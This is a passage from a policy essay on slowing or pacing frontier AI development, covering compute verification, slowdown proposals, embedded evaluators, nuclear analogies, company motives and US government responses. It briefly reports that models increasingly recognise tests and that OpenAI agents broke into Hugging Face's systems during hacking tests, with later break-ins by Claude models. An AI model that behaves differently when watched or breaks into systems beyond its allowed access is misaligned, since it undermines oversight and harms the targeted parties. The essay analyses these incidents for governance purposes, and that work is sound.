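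Records of how a company does its research may be more useful to inspectors. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed publishing how much of the research AI performs, how well people can oversee and stop AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. IFP would add how much compute goes to experiments that AI designed, how often people review AI's work, and how far internal models are ahead of public ones. A company could manipulate some of these figures by changing what it counts as work led by AI, but inspectors could compare them with its logs, which they can't do with a forecast.

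Outside tests of models would be another check, because a sudden unexplained improvement could be a sign of forbidden research. But testers would need access to the internal models, and models are getting better at recognizing tests. Scher therefore considers an unusual score a reason to investigate, not proof of a violation.

### What would still get through?

More efficient algorithms gradually weaken any compute limit. Suppose that each year, developers need only a third as much compute as the year before to train an equally capable model. After three years, a model that once took 10,000 chips to train would take about 370. Governments could lower the limit to compensate, but they would then have to find much smaller sites, which are the hardest to detect.

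Countries could also restrict research that makes algorithms more efficient. Scher lists 28 ways to verify such restrictions, including having AI systems review a company's code, but is unsure how well countries could verify them. He guesses that criminal penalties would cut this research to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level, though he calls that figure speculative. He also warns that governments could misuse some of the verification methods for surveillance or political repression. Monitoring what researchers work on is much more intrusive than counting chips, and a democratic government would need very strong evidence of danger to justify it.

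Undeclared sites will become a bigger problem as AI research becomes more automated. Today, a secret project needs chips and rare experts, who might reveal it. Once AI can do most of the research, the project will need only chips and a capable model. It could use a published model, since IFP estimates that Chinese and open-weight models are only about eight months behind the frontier.

These problems get worse the longer a slowdown lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rival countries in which each can pay to monitor the other. The agreement can hold as long as enough monitoring to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. But compute keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats needs less and less time to reach the frozen frontier, and its rival has less time to respond. In one of Gan's examples, cooperation can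 last 18.9 months.

That number depends on the assumptions, but it falls within the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain. An agreement that also limited chip production might last longer, because the time needed to cheat would shrink more slowly.

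## Who would decide to slow down, and under what rules?

Even if inspectors established that AI research had doubled in speed, someone would still have to decide how to respond. The signatories asked for "governance tools" without describing them. Any scheme for slowing AI development has to specify what triggers a slowdown, who orders it, how they enforce it, and how it ends. The published proposals differ on all four points, and most give less detail on how a slowdown would end than on how it would start.

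### The main proposals

The idea of tying a pause to a discovery goes back to a 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett. *Coordinated pausing* proposed that several developers pause when one model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws or designing biological weapons. The developers would also restrict access to similar models already in use and stop publishing related research, and they could resume only after meeting certain safety thresholds. The pause letter earlier that year had asked for a pause of at least six months regardless of test results.

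In June 2026, Anthropic called for an option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Several well-funded labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to verify that the others had stopped. Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It wrote that a credible pause needs rules for what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but it left all three open and promised to organize discussions about such questions. It also wrote that one lab could pause alone immediately, but this would mainly change which company was in front.

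On September 3, five state legislators from New York, Illinois and California called on every frontier lab to immediately set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). All five had sponsored state laws on frontier AI safety. The labs would negotiate the framework together and let third parties verify it. They would keep working together until progress on alignment and safety had "demonstrably surpassed" the pace of their race for capabilities.

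Nine days later, Amodei published a plan with three steps:

1. Embedded evaluators. Every frontier company gives a team of outside assessors, such as METR, ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators check that the company follows its safety practices and keeps its commitments, and they report incidents. They also help assess the alignment of finished models and of the training processes that produce them. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once and called on governments to require it of other frontier companies.
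2. Coordination among democracies. Frontier companies in democratic countries establish common safety standards and limits on "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei concedes that some of this is legally difficult and will need government support.
3. Global coordination. The US and other democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible, and take seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

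The steps need not happen strictly in order, and Amodei expects some to be much harder than others. He wants companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and he wants outside evaluators to confirm that they have. He does not want companies to halt training.

Plan A, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in July, is more ambitious. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox explain that the two countries make a verified deal to ban "runaway intelligence explosions", then spend a cautious decade solving alignment and spreading the technology's power widely. *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* adds that the deal depends on large data centers and scarce chips being hard to hide. The economy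 still roughly doubles every year, so this "slowdown" would feel extremely fast to anyone living through it.

While preparing Plan A, Kokotajlo had estimated the odds of five kinds of outcome. He revised them when the employees' statement came out, and Mowshowitz describes him as substantially more optimistic that people will choose wisely. Kokotajlo attributed the changes largely to the statement but also to other evidence from the previous two months, and he stressed that all the numbers were guesses. He seems right to have become more optimistic, since the statement showed that many insiders would support preparing for a slowdown. But Plan A needs action from the US and Chinese governments, and a petition by company employees is weak evidence of what either will do.

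Others have suggested only where to begin. Dean Ball of OpenAI would start with the US and China, then add the countries that would follow their lead. Tim Fist of IFP would start with state capacity (officials with the skills and resources to oversee frontier AI), transparency and export controls. A government could follow both suggestions, but Chinese leaders might be less interested in a deal with a country that was tightening restrictions on their access to chips.

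| Proposal | Trigger | Who orders it | Enforcement | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaga and Schuett, 2023 | A model fails a test for dangerous capabilities | Each developer, or a contract, a shared auditor or a law | From public pressure to fines, depending on the version | Developers meet safety thresholds |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Left open | Frontier developers in several countries | Each verifies that the others have stopped | Left open |
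| Bores and colleagues, September 2026 | The present race | The companies together | Third parties verify; no penalty specified | Safety progress outpaces the race |
| Amodei, September and November 2026 | A significantly more capable model, or capabilities that outgrow safeguards | Companies at first, then US law, then international agreements | Evaluators; testers who can block training and release | A waiting period runs out, or safeguards catch up |
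| AI Futures Project, July 2026 | The present race | The US and Chinese governments | Verified control of large data centers | Superintelligence arrives in 2040 |

### What would trigger a slowdown?

Alaga and Schuett would set the danger threshold high because a pause is intrusive, but they also consider it crucial not to miss a dangerous model. They leave the exact level open, and an invented example shows why it is hard to choose. Suppose developers test 100 models, two of which are dangerous. If the test catches 90 percent of dangerous models and wrongly fails 5 percent of safe ones, it will fail 1.8 dangerous models and 4.9 safe ones on average. Almost three quarters of the resulting pauses would be false alarms, and each would interrupt work at several companies. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more of the dangerous models.

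A test result also comes too late if the model does damage during the test. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack, the kind of test Alaga and Schuett had in mind.

Amodei's November proposals for legislation would apply earlier in a model's development. Parekh (2026) explains in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that companies at or near the frontier would have to assess the risks whenever they started training a frontier model or using one internally. Government testers or licensed third parties could block internal training as well as releases. The law would also set capability thresholds, and a company could not train or deploy a model beyond them unless its safety and security had improved to match.

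Amodei's speed limit on recursive self-improvement would require a company that finished a significantly more capable model to wait before using it to improve the next one, even if no one had discovered a danger. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that he recommends waiting 60 to 90 days, although Anthropic has so far adopted only 14.

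If every model in a chain must wait *W* days before it helps to build the next, the chain can have no more than 365/*W* links in a year:

| Waiting period | Most links in a year |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 |
| 60 days | 6 |
| 90 days | 4 |

The true number would be lower, because building each model also takes time. A 60-day wait would add at most a third to a cycle that now takes 180 days. If automation cut the cycle to 10 days, the same wait would make it seven times as long. So the rule would slow companies relatively little today and most when progress was fastest, which makes it one of the better ideas in any of these proposals.

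The waiting requirement does not limit how large each improvement can be, though, and researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait. A company could also avoid waiting by making a series of small improvements, none of them "significant". Regulators could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that had completed its wait, but they would need a reliable measure of capability.

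Whatever the trigger for slowing down, someone has to judge whether a company has reached it. After Anthropic's two November announcements about its own threshold, a competitor would be unlikely to accept Anthropic as the judge.

### Who would give the order?

The employees asked the government to act, while the state legislators asked the companies, though not as a replacement for laws. The legislators expected AI to advance faster than governments could respond. Amodei made a similar complaint in June in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, comparing political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello to another tree.

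The companies could act faster, but they would run a high antitrust risk if they negotiated a contract with each other to slow down, and state legislators can't exempt anyone from federal law. The companies would also be setting their own rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that Amodei's proposals would all benefit Anthropic, partly because Amodei wants the government to require testing practices that Anthropic already follows. Karpf expects the proposals to be "subject to revision if-and-when they get in Anthropic’s way".

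A rule can benefit Anthropic and still reduce the danger, so it is better judged by whether it would bind the company even when compliance became expensive, which a voluntary commitment would not. Amodei's November proposals are stronger on this point than the plan Karpf was criticizing, because a law that let testers block training would apply to Anthropic even if the company objected to the result.

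At the end of September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". A voluntary accord may improve safety practices, but it gives no one outside a company the power to order a slowdown.

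Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote when he signed that democratic decisions about the pace of AI development are impossible without information about what the companies are doing. He would start by requiring companies to be more open about training, internal use of models, the pace of progress, and risks and safeguards. This is close to Fist's starting point. A government would need this openness for almost any of the schemes in the table, though it would not slow development by itself.

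People also disagree about which countries should decide. Nearly all frontier developers are American or Chinese, so Ball is probably right that two governments could achieve a great deal without waiting for the rest. But other countries would share the risks without having a say. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects to Amodei's second step for this reason. It recommends a United Nations process on verification and a central role in setting standards for the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks. It also proposes that a body with wider legitimacy than any one coalition certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

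Such a body would be fairer but would take much longer to create. If full automation of AI research could arrive in 2027, the US and China would have to begin before the body existed. They could still give other countries a role in setting standards from the start, without needing their approval for every decision.

### Would the evaluators be independent?

Amodei defends embedded evaluators by pointing to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. The comparison is useful because these supervisors can see a problem developing, while an annual auditor may find only the consequences. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. In September, Anthropic was inviting evaluators in voluntarily.

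Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that evaluators who earned a fifth of that for similar work would eventually apply for jobs there, and that those who earned as much would probably depend on funders with a stake in the company. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron before Enron collapsed in 2001.

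David Sacks, the former White House adviser, has also challenged METR's independence, but he could accept limited auditing rules if the auditors were truly independent. Karpf quotes the writer SE Gyges, who considers METR too small for the job and says it "has no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic’s discretion".

These critics are right that METR lacks authority, but there is less reason to think that it tells Anthropic what the company wants to hear. In November, a few weeks after Amodei had called for slower progress, METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (ABC News, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*, 2026). METR has also disputed some of Anthropic's own assessments, although Anthropic decided which of METR's evidence the public could see.

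Lawmakers could copy more of the banking system than Amodei mentioned in September. American national banks pay fees to the agency that supervises them, but they can't choose another supervisor or withhold the fees because they dislike a finding. Senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking a job at a bank they examined. Similar rules for AI would answer much of Karpf's objection about pay and jobs. Amodei's November proposals include a legal requirement for embedded evaluators, which would at least prevent a company from sending them away.

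Legal authority is not enough if supervisors hesitate to use it. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve concluded that its supervisors had found serious weaknesses at the bank but had not made it fix them quickly enough. An AI evaluator might have much less time. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's systems three days after they began looking for outside help, so evaluators would need the power to stop a training run or test immediately and argue about it afterward.

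### How far does the nuclear comparison hold?

An agreement between the US and China would need a different kind of enforcement, because no regulator can fine a foreign government. Anthropic cited the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 as evidence that rivals can verify limits on a complex technology. The US and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, and by 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of them.

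The missiles were large and had only one purpose. The treaty banned the entire class, so an inspector could prove a violation by finding a single hidden missile. AI chips can also be counted, but owning one does not prove a violation, because the same chip can run a hospital's software or an experiment in AI research. Nobody can count ideas for better algorithms, and anyone with a copy of a model can make another in minutes.

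Cheating could also matter more than it did in nuclear arms control. A few hidden missiles would not have decided a war when each side had thousands of warheads, but a few months of hidden AI research might give a country a decisive lead if recursive self-improvement works as the signatories fear. Anthropic warns that whoever continues while others pause "could inherit the lead". An AI agreement would therefore need a way to detect smaller violations, and to do so sooner.

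Another difference is that the superpowers saved money by building fewer missiles, whereas companies and governments expect to earn enormous sums from better AI and so give up more by keeping a deal.

Inspections of civilian nuclear power are a closer parallel to an AI agreement than missile treaties are. Uranium and plutonium, like chips, have both peaceful and dangerous uses, and few countries can produce them in the necessary form. International inspectors check that nobody diverts the material to weapons while power plants keep operating. They treat about 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for one bomb. AI has no such fixed quantity, because the compute needed to reach a given capability keeps falling as algorithms improve. An AI agreement would therefore need regular revision to stay as strict as when it began.

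Arms control is most encouraging about the politics, because the US and the Soviet Union made these agreements while they were preparing to fight each other. This shows that rivals need verification and a shared fear more than trust. They also began modestly, with a direct communications link in 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis, and agreed on the first limits on their strategic weapons in 1972. In his November essay, Amodei welcomed the White House's steps toward an incident hotline with China. That hotline could be a similar beginning. But Anthropic notes that building the infrastructure and trust for arms control took decades and adds, "We don't have that long."

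Much as in arms control, the ultimate penalty for cheating would be that the other side could abandon the deal. The US left the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating it. The threat of a renewed race may deter cheating early in a slowdown, but it will be less convincing if the cheater has already gained a large lead.

### How would a slowdown end?

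Even some signatories worry that a slowdown might never end. Vie McCoy of OpenAI promised to fight a permanent pause and a "bureaucratic hell of endless unachievable gates to proceed". A pause could become permanent without anyone intending it if developers had to show that their models were safe before resuming and nobody knew how to show it.

A slowdown with a fixed end date has the opposite problem, because it ends whether or not the safety work is done. As a compromise, each slowdown could expire after, say, six months unless the responsible authority publicly justified an extension. Officials would then have to explain why the danger remained, instead of companies having to prove that it was gone. Amodei's waiting period comes closest to this, since it applies to one model at a time and ends on a known date.

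Nuclear history gives some reason to doubt that an expiry date would hold. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognized only five countries as nuclear-weapon states, and it originally ran for 25 years. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. Most of them considered this a success, because the treaty had helped to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. But the five still have their special status and their nuclear weapons, although they promised to negotiate toward disarmament. A temporary AI agreement led by the US and China could become permanent in the same way if ending it looked more dangerous than keeping it.

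Progress might jump when a slowdown ended, so it would be safer to raise the limits gradually. Plan A is designed to keep the slowdown reversible, which makes sense, but a government could then easily abandon it when its priorities change.

### Could a few people end up with too much power?

An authority that could inspect and stop frontier AI research would have great power over a valuable technology. It might delay companies whose owners had criticized the government while exempting military projects. Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Faggella, a commentator who supports the employees' statement, warning of "international tyranny and lock-in". Faggella considers the opposite extreme, releasing uncontrollable AI everywhere, equally terrible and sees the statement as an attempt to land near the middle.

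Amodei has recognized part of this danger. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* notes that his June essay treats the state as both a legitimate protector and a possible instrument of AI-powered tyranny. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz answers people who find that plan authoritarian by saying that dealing with big problems often has real downsides, and that this is not the same as authoritarianism. He is right, but the distinction leaves open what would stop a government from misusing its new powers.

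Kokotajlo and his coauthors think an uncontrolled race could itself give a small group of executives, officials or states a monopoly over superintelligence. Axios reports that they want multiple companies in multiple countries to develop AI slowly and safely instead. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* lists radical transparency and broad access to AI as parts of the plan. It is harder for a government to favor a secret project of its own when outsiders can see the research, and no developer can easily dominate the others if several remain similarly capable.

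These safeguards make the slowdown harder to run. Each additional developer near the frontier must also comply, and a secret project would need less time to overtake the rest. Publishing research would help any country that was cheating. Plan A therefore depends more on verification than a deal among a few companies would, and the tools for verification are not ready.

Whether pacing would entrench today's leading companies depends on the rule. A speed limit that applies only near the frontier, as Amodei proposes, holds back the leaders and gives smaller competitors time to catch up. An expensive license for every developer would favor the leaders. Alaga and Schuett's recommendation that participating developers not openly release frontier models might also favor them. The recommendation is well founded, since nobody can recall an open model, but it would leave the strongest models with companies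 that control who may use them.

Amodei would also keep some power outside any new federal regulator. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's view that a federal law should set minimum requirements that states are mostly free to exceed, and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits. These provisions would help if the regulator became too close to the companies, but a company that the regulator stopped without good reason would still need a quick appeal to a court.

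## Would the leading companies profit from a slowdown?

People reasonably wonder what an industry's leaders would gain from the limits they ask for. Critics of Anthropic and OpenAI suspect that a slowdown would keep the two companies ahead, and that new rules would hurt smaller developers and open-weight models most. They also suspect that warnings about AI serve as advertising for it, and that Anthropic was preparing investors for a share sale. The worry about smaller developers is the most serious, because badly designed rules could hurt them. The suspicion about the share sale is based mostly on timing. A long slowdown could also cost the leaders a great deal, since they have promised to spend enormous sums on data centers.

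### Would it freeze the ranking?

In late May 2026, a funding round valued Anthropic at $965 billion, more than OpenAI. On June 4, the company called for an option to slow or pause frontier development. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) presents the self-interest critique most fully. It cites Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, who asked whether Anthropic wanted to freeze the competition or to slow its rivals while it developed its own models. It also notes that Amodei did not sign the 2023 pause letter and came to support a pause when his company's valuation was at its peak.

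A slowdown protects the leading company only if its rivals slow down too. Suppose a rival is six months behind. If every company drops to half speed, the rival needs 12 months to reach the leader's present level, so the leader keeps its advantage for twice as long. If only the leader drops to half speed, its lead shrinks to three months after six months and disappears after a year. Amodei's proposed speed limit would let developers well behind the frontier catch up, but it would also bind Anthropic's closest rivals and might preserve Anthropic's lead over them.

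The 2023 letter is weak evidence for the critics. It asked for a six-month pause only on training models stronger than GPT-4. Anthropic's models were weaker, so the company could have used the pause to catch up with OpenAI. If Amodei had cared only about Anthropic's position relative to its competitors, he would have had a good reason to sign.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale that the core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. A limit on recursive self-improvement would interrupt that plan, but it would also stop rivals from achieving self-improvement first, which is valuable to a company that isn't sure of winning. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, when Mowshowitz thinks it struggled against OpenAI.

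Mowshowitz also finds that Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators even if other companies don't, but wants other pacing measures to apply to the whole industry. This is consistent with its decision in February to drop its pledge never to train a model without a prior guarantee that its safety measures were adequate. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*). A company protecting its rank among AI companies would behave this way, but so would one that sincerely wanted a slowdown and feared being the only one to slow down.

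### What could the leaders lose?

*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic has made about $750 billion in computing commitments. Some contracts require minimum payments even if demand falls, while customers can cut their use fairly quickly. Missing certain payments could trigger defaults on other agreements and endanger the company's access to computing.

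A rough calculation shows how much these commitments depend on growth. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, about 47 percent more than in the second. If revenue kept growing that fast every quarter, the company would take in $750 billion more in about 21 months. That would take over four years at 10 percent growth per quarter, and about 11 years with no growth. The calculation only indicates scale, because the payments are not all due at once and revenue also has to cover other costs.

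If progress at the frontier slowed, companies could still sell their existing models to more customers and spend less on replacing them. A mild slowdown that bound every competitor might therefore raise profits for a while, but a long one would threaten share prices that depend on rapid growth. Basu notes that Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion.

Anthropic also has a selfish reason to want careful rivals, though on this point its interest largely matches the public's. It warns in its prospectus that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could damage its business (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*).

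### Would rules burden smaller developers more?

Many compliance costs are the same for large and small companies. Suppose testing and paperwork cost each developer $20 million a year. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in that much in under three hours, while a startup with $100 million in annual revenue would spend a fifth of its revenue on them.

Many critics of the July statement saw it as an attempt by established companies to keep competitors from catching up. The AI Daily Brief reports that Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, called it outrageous for the two leading labs to seek constraints on the whole sector. David Sacks accused the companies of wanting a cartel, and had earlier accused Anthropic of trying to suppress cheaper open-source alternatives.

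The employees did not propose a rule, but one limited to the frontier would spare most small developers. Open-weight developers would be harder to exempt, because a free model can be nearly as capable as the best closed ones, as China's Kimi K3 was in July. Responding to the debate about such models that month, Amodei wrote that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He argued that forbidding American businesses to use them would not stop criminals or authoritarian governments.

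He instead proposed mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also wanted stricter enforcement of export controls and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. The same test could still be harder for an open model to pass, because its developer can't monitor users or withdraw the model, and users can remove its safeguards. The extra difficulty would reflect a real difference in risk. But the crackdown and the export controls would directly hinder some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors, so lawmakers should ask for separate evidence that each measure is necessary.

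### The letter for open-weight models

On July 24, four days before the employees' statement, a coalition led by Nvidia and Microsoft published the letter "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". Fortune (2026) reports that the coalition urged policymakers to promote open-weight models as a key to keeping the US ahead in technology. Meta and Palantir were among the first signatories. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI signed that weekend, although both sell mostly closed models, while Anthropic did not sign. Microsoft eventually closed the list at more than 270 companies and organizations.

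The signatories argued that closed models are not inherently safe, since people can breach or misuse them too. They agreed that unlawful copying from closed models is a legitimate concern, but wanted the government to handle it with "targeted legal and commercial frameworks rather than sweeping restrictions". The White House was then debating what to do about Chinese models, and Willison reads the letter as an attempt to prevent a ban or limits.

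Companies and organizations signed this letter, whereas individuals signed *Pacing the Frontier*, so the letter reveals less about what employees think and more about commercial interests. The State of AI points out that Nvidia would sell more chips if thousands of companies ran their own models, then adds, "None of that makes the argument wrong." The letter's supporters had different interests, however. Amazon and Google signed even though they own nearly 15 percent and about 14 percent of Anthropic, respectively, as *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'* (Dina, 2026) reports.

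Supporting open models does not require opposing pacing. OpenAI backed both the July statement and the open-weights letter within days, and about 250 employees of Google and Meta signed the statement after their employers had signed the letter. Someone could consistently support free publication of most models and a limit on the speed of automated research inside the largest companies. The two positions would conflict under a pacing scheme that prohibited open release at the frontier, as Alaga and Schuett recommended for participating developers in their own scheme. Some of the 270 organizations may well oppose any form of pacing, but signing the letter did not commit them to that.

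### Are the warnings advertising?

Sam Altman called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing" before he supported the July statement. Others said much the same about Anthropic's June essay. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that the essay was "a genuine call to slow down". Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, complained that the big companies were all joining a "hype train".

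The suspicion is understandable because the same facts can be evidence of both danger and a useful product. Anthropic's figures on how much code Claude writes are one example. In April the company declined to release Mythos Preview publicly because it was so good at finding security flaws, and instead gave access to about 40 organizations. By June it had expanded the program to about 150. Restricting the model for that reason was probably also a very effective way to interest security departments in it.

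But frightening people about your own product is a risky way to sell it. On June 12, eight days after the essay, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's two strongest models, and the company withdrew them from all customers until July 1. Fudan University suggests, apparently as a joke, that officials had read the essay closely. There is no evidence that the essay caused the order, but a company that calls its technology dangerous risks persuading the government to restrict it. The later break-ins by Claude models were even worse publicity.

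Robert O'Callahan, a Google engineer who signed the July statement, answered the accusation in a blog post, *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (O'Callahan, 2026). He wrote that every signatory he knew was sincere. He suspects that people look for hidden motives partly because it would be disturbing if the signatories meant what they wrote, and adds, "Well, we do and it is disturbing." His word is decent evidence about his colleagues but much weaker evidence about executives he doesn't know. A sincere warning can still help sales. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has sped up is better evidence about whether the warning is true than anyone's motives are.

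### Was Anthropic preparing its share sale?

On June 1, Anthropic announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration for an initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of a company's shares to the public. It published the essay three days later. Anthropic's reputation for safety sets it apart from its rivals, so reminding investors of that reputation could have been useful. On November 19 the company raised $81.3 billion, the most in any IPO (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). The shares closed that day 17 percent above the offer price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

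The timing is weak evidence, though. Almost six months passed between the filing and the first day of trading, so anything Anthropic published that summer came shortly before a share sale. In early May, before the filing, Jack Clark had already publicly predicted recursive self-improvement. It is also not obvious that investors pay extra for caution. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) warned that some investors might discount the stock because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests against its mission.

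Anthropic's prospectus warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) highlights another of its warnings, that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Ortutay counts 93 pages of risk factors out of 335. Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks the company mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. The risk section is poor evidence that Anthropic is sincere, because companies have to disclose risks to investors and can be sued if they don't. But if talk of extinction sold shares, Anthropic would have had little reason to play it down.

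OpenAI, by contrast, delayed its public offering. On September 12, Altman confirmed that the company would not go public in 2026, explaining that it had "a lot of stuff to do", including working out what safety and alignment would require (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). The delay was not much of a sacrifice, since by the end of the month OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. The delay also postponed the publication of a prospectus. Still, Altman gave safety as a reason not to go public, which critics who believe that safety talk helps sell shares have to explain.

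### What about the signatories' own shares?

Many signatories own part of their employer or expect to. Anthropic's staff could sell only 10 percent of their shares on the first day of trading, so in July the value of most of their holdings still depended on share prices many months away. A slowdown could lower those prices by reducing growth, but it could also protect them by holding back competitors or preventing a disaster. Even an employee who cared only about money would have found it hard to tell which effect would be larger.

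One signature among 1,300 also has very little influence on whether a slowdown happens. An ordinary employee therefore had almost no financial reason to sign or to refuse, and career worries probably mattered more. The anonymous signatories could not gain a public reputation for caring about safety. The co-founders are different because they own much more and can steer company policy. Mowshowitz reports that a special share class will let Anthropic's founders largely keep running the company after the IPO.

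Some signatories themselves distrusted commercial motives. In his comment in *Pacing the Frontier*, Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI wrote that he was "firmly opposed to regulatory capture", in which companies come to control the rules meant to restrain them. Toby Scales of Google wrote that the "demands of capital markets" must not be the only force shaping AI's effects. Jacob Coxon, another signatory, resigned from Anthropic two months before its shares began trading. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) quotes his warning that the leading labs were "gambling with our lives".

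### Why a motive doesn't settle the argument

A person's motive affects how much to trust what they say. Suppose a reader thinks a danger is equally likely to be real or imaginary. If a disinterested expert would warn of it 90 percent of the time when it is real and 10 percent of the time when it isn't, a warning should raise the reader's estimate that the danger is real from 50 to 90 percent. If a company that profits from warnings would warn 90 percent of the time when the danger is real and 60 percent when it isn't, its warning should raise the estimate only to 60 percent. The company's warning is much weaker evidence than the expert's, but it should still raise the estimate rather than lower it.

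Readers do not need to trust AI companies to evaluate an argument they can check themselves. The logic of the prisoner's dilemma is the same whoever describes it, and people with no shares in AI companies, such as Nate Soares of MIRI, want far stronger limits than the companies do. Claims that depend on a company's private data, including the evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's report, deserve more skepticism. The companies' motives also help readers decide which details of a proposed law to read most closely.

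### Which rules would favor incumbents least?

If limits apply only near the frontier, the threshold should be based on the model, not the size of its developer. Otherwise, a large company could avoid the limits by funding a small one. The same threshold could determine which open models need testing before publication, with weaker models exempt. In her comment, Dawn Song of Meta asked for measured assessments of risk instead of "arbitrary thresholds" that stifle innovation.

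Rules that covered only model releases would favor incumbents, because a rich company could keep improving its private models while a startup that depends on releasing its work had to wait. The government could fund testing with fees that rise with revenue, so that a startup would pay less than Anthropic.

Companies will have to supply much of the evidence, but they should not decide who passes. Prakash Murugesan, a research engineer at Meta, wrote that scientists, engineers and publicly accountable officials should set the guardrails, not any single private entity. Those officials would need limits on taking jobs at the companies, like the limits on senior bank examiners, or they could favor the incumbents even under well-written rules.

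## How have governments responded?

No government has started the effort the employees asked for, though several have taken up parts of it. President Trump rejected a slowdown in September and signed a voluntary safety accord with six companies two weeks later. Members of Congress have written bills that would let officials block dangerous models, and one draft would also let them limit how fast capabilities grow. France and the UN Secretary-General have called for international cooperation on AI safety, but neither the US nor China signed the French-led declaration.

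### US policy when the statement appeared

By July, the US government was deciding which frontier models the public could use, although it officially opposed regulating AI. Axios' *AI+ Government* newsletter had called this a "shadow AI policy" in June. The administration had repealed Biden-era requirements and argued against new ones, but it was intervening company by company without stating any rules.

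The published part of the policy was an executive order from June. Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, notes that the order's two key provisions both use the word "voluntary". One creates a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can work together on fixing software flaws. The other calls for a framework for reviewing frontier models. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) says this framework would give the government access to the models up to 30 days before release. The order says it does not create any mandatory licensing. Just Security argues that the courts would have stopped the president from imposing licensing without a law to base it on.

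That month, the Commerce Department used its existing powers to impose export controls on Anthropic, covering Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described the result as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the version open to the public. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone for almost three weeks, probably because it could not easily check every user's nationality.

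According to PYMNTS, a business news site, the administration also pressed OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners that officials had approved. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called this an "opaque, almost vibes-based system". He blamed officials who had dismissed the risks and so had never hired the experts they now needed.

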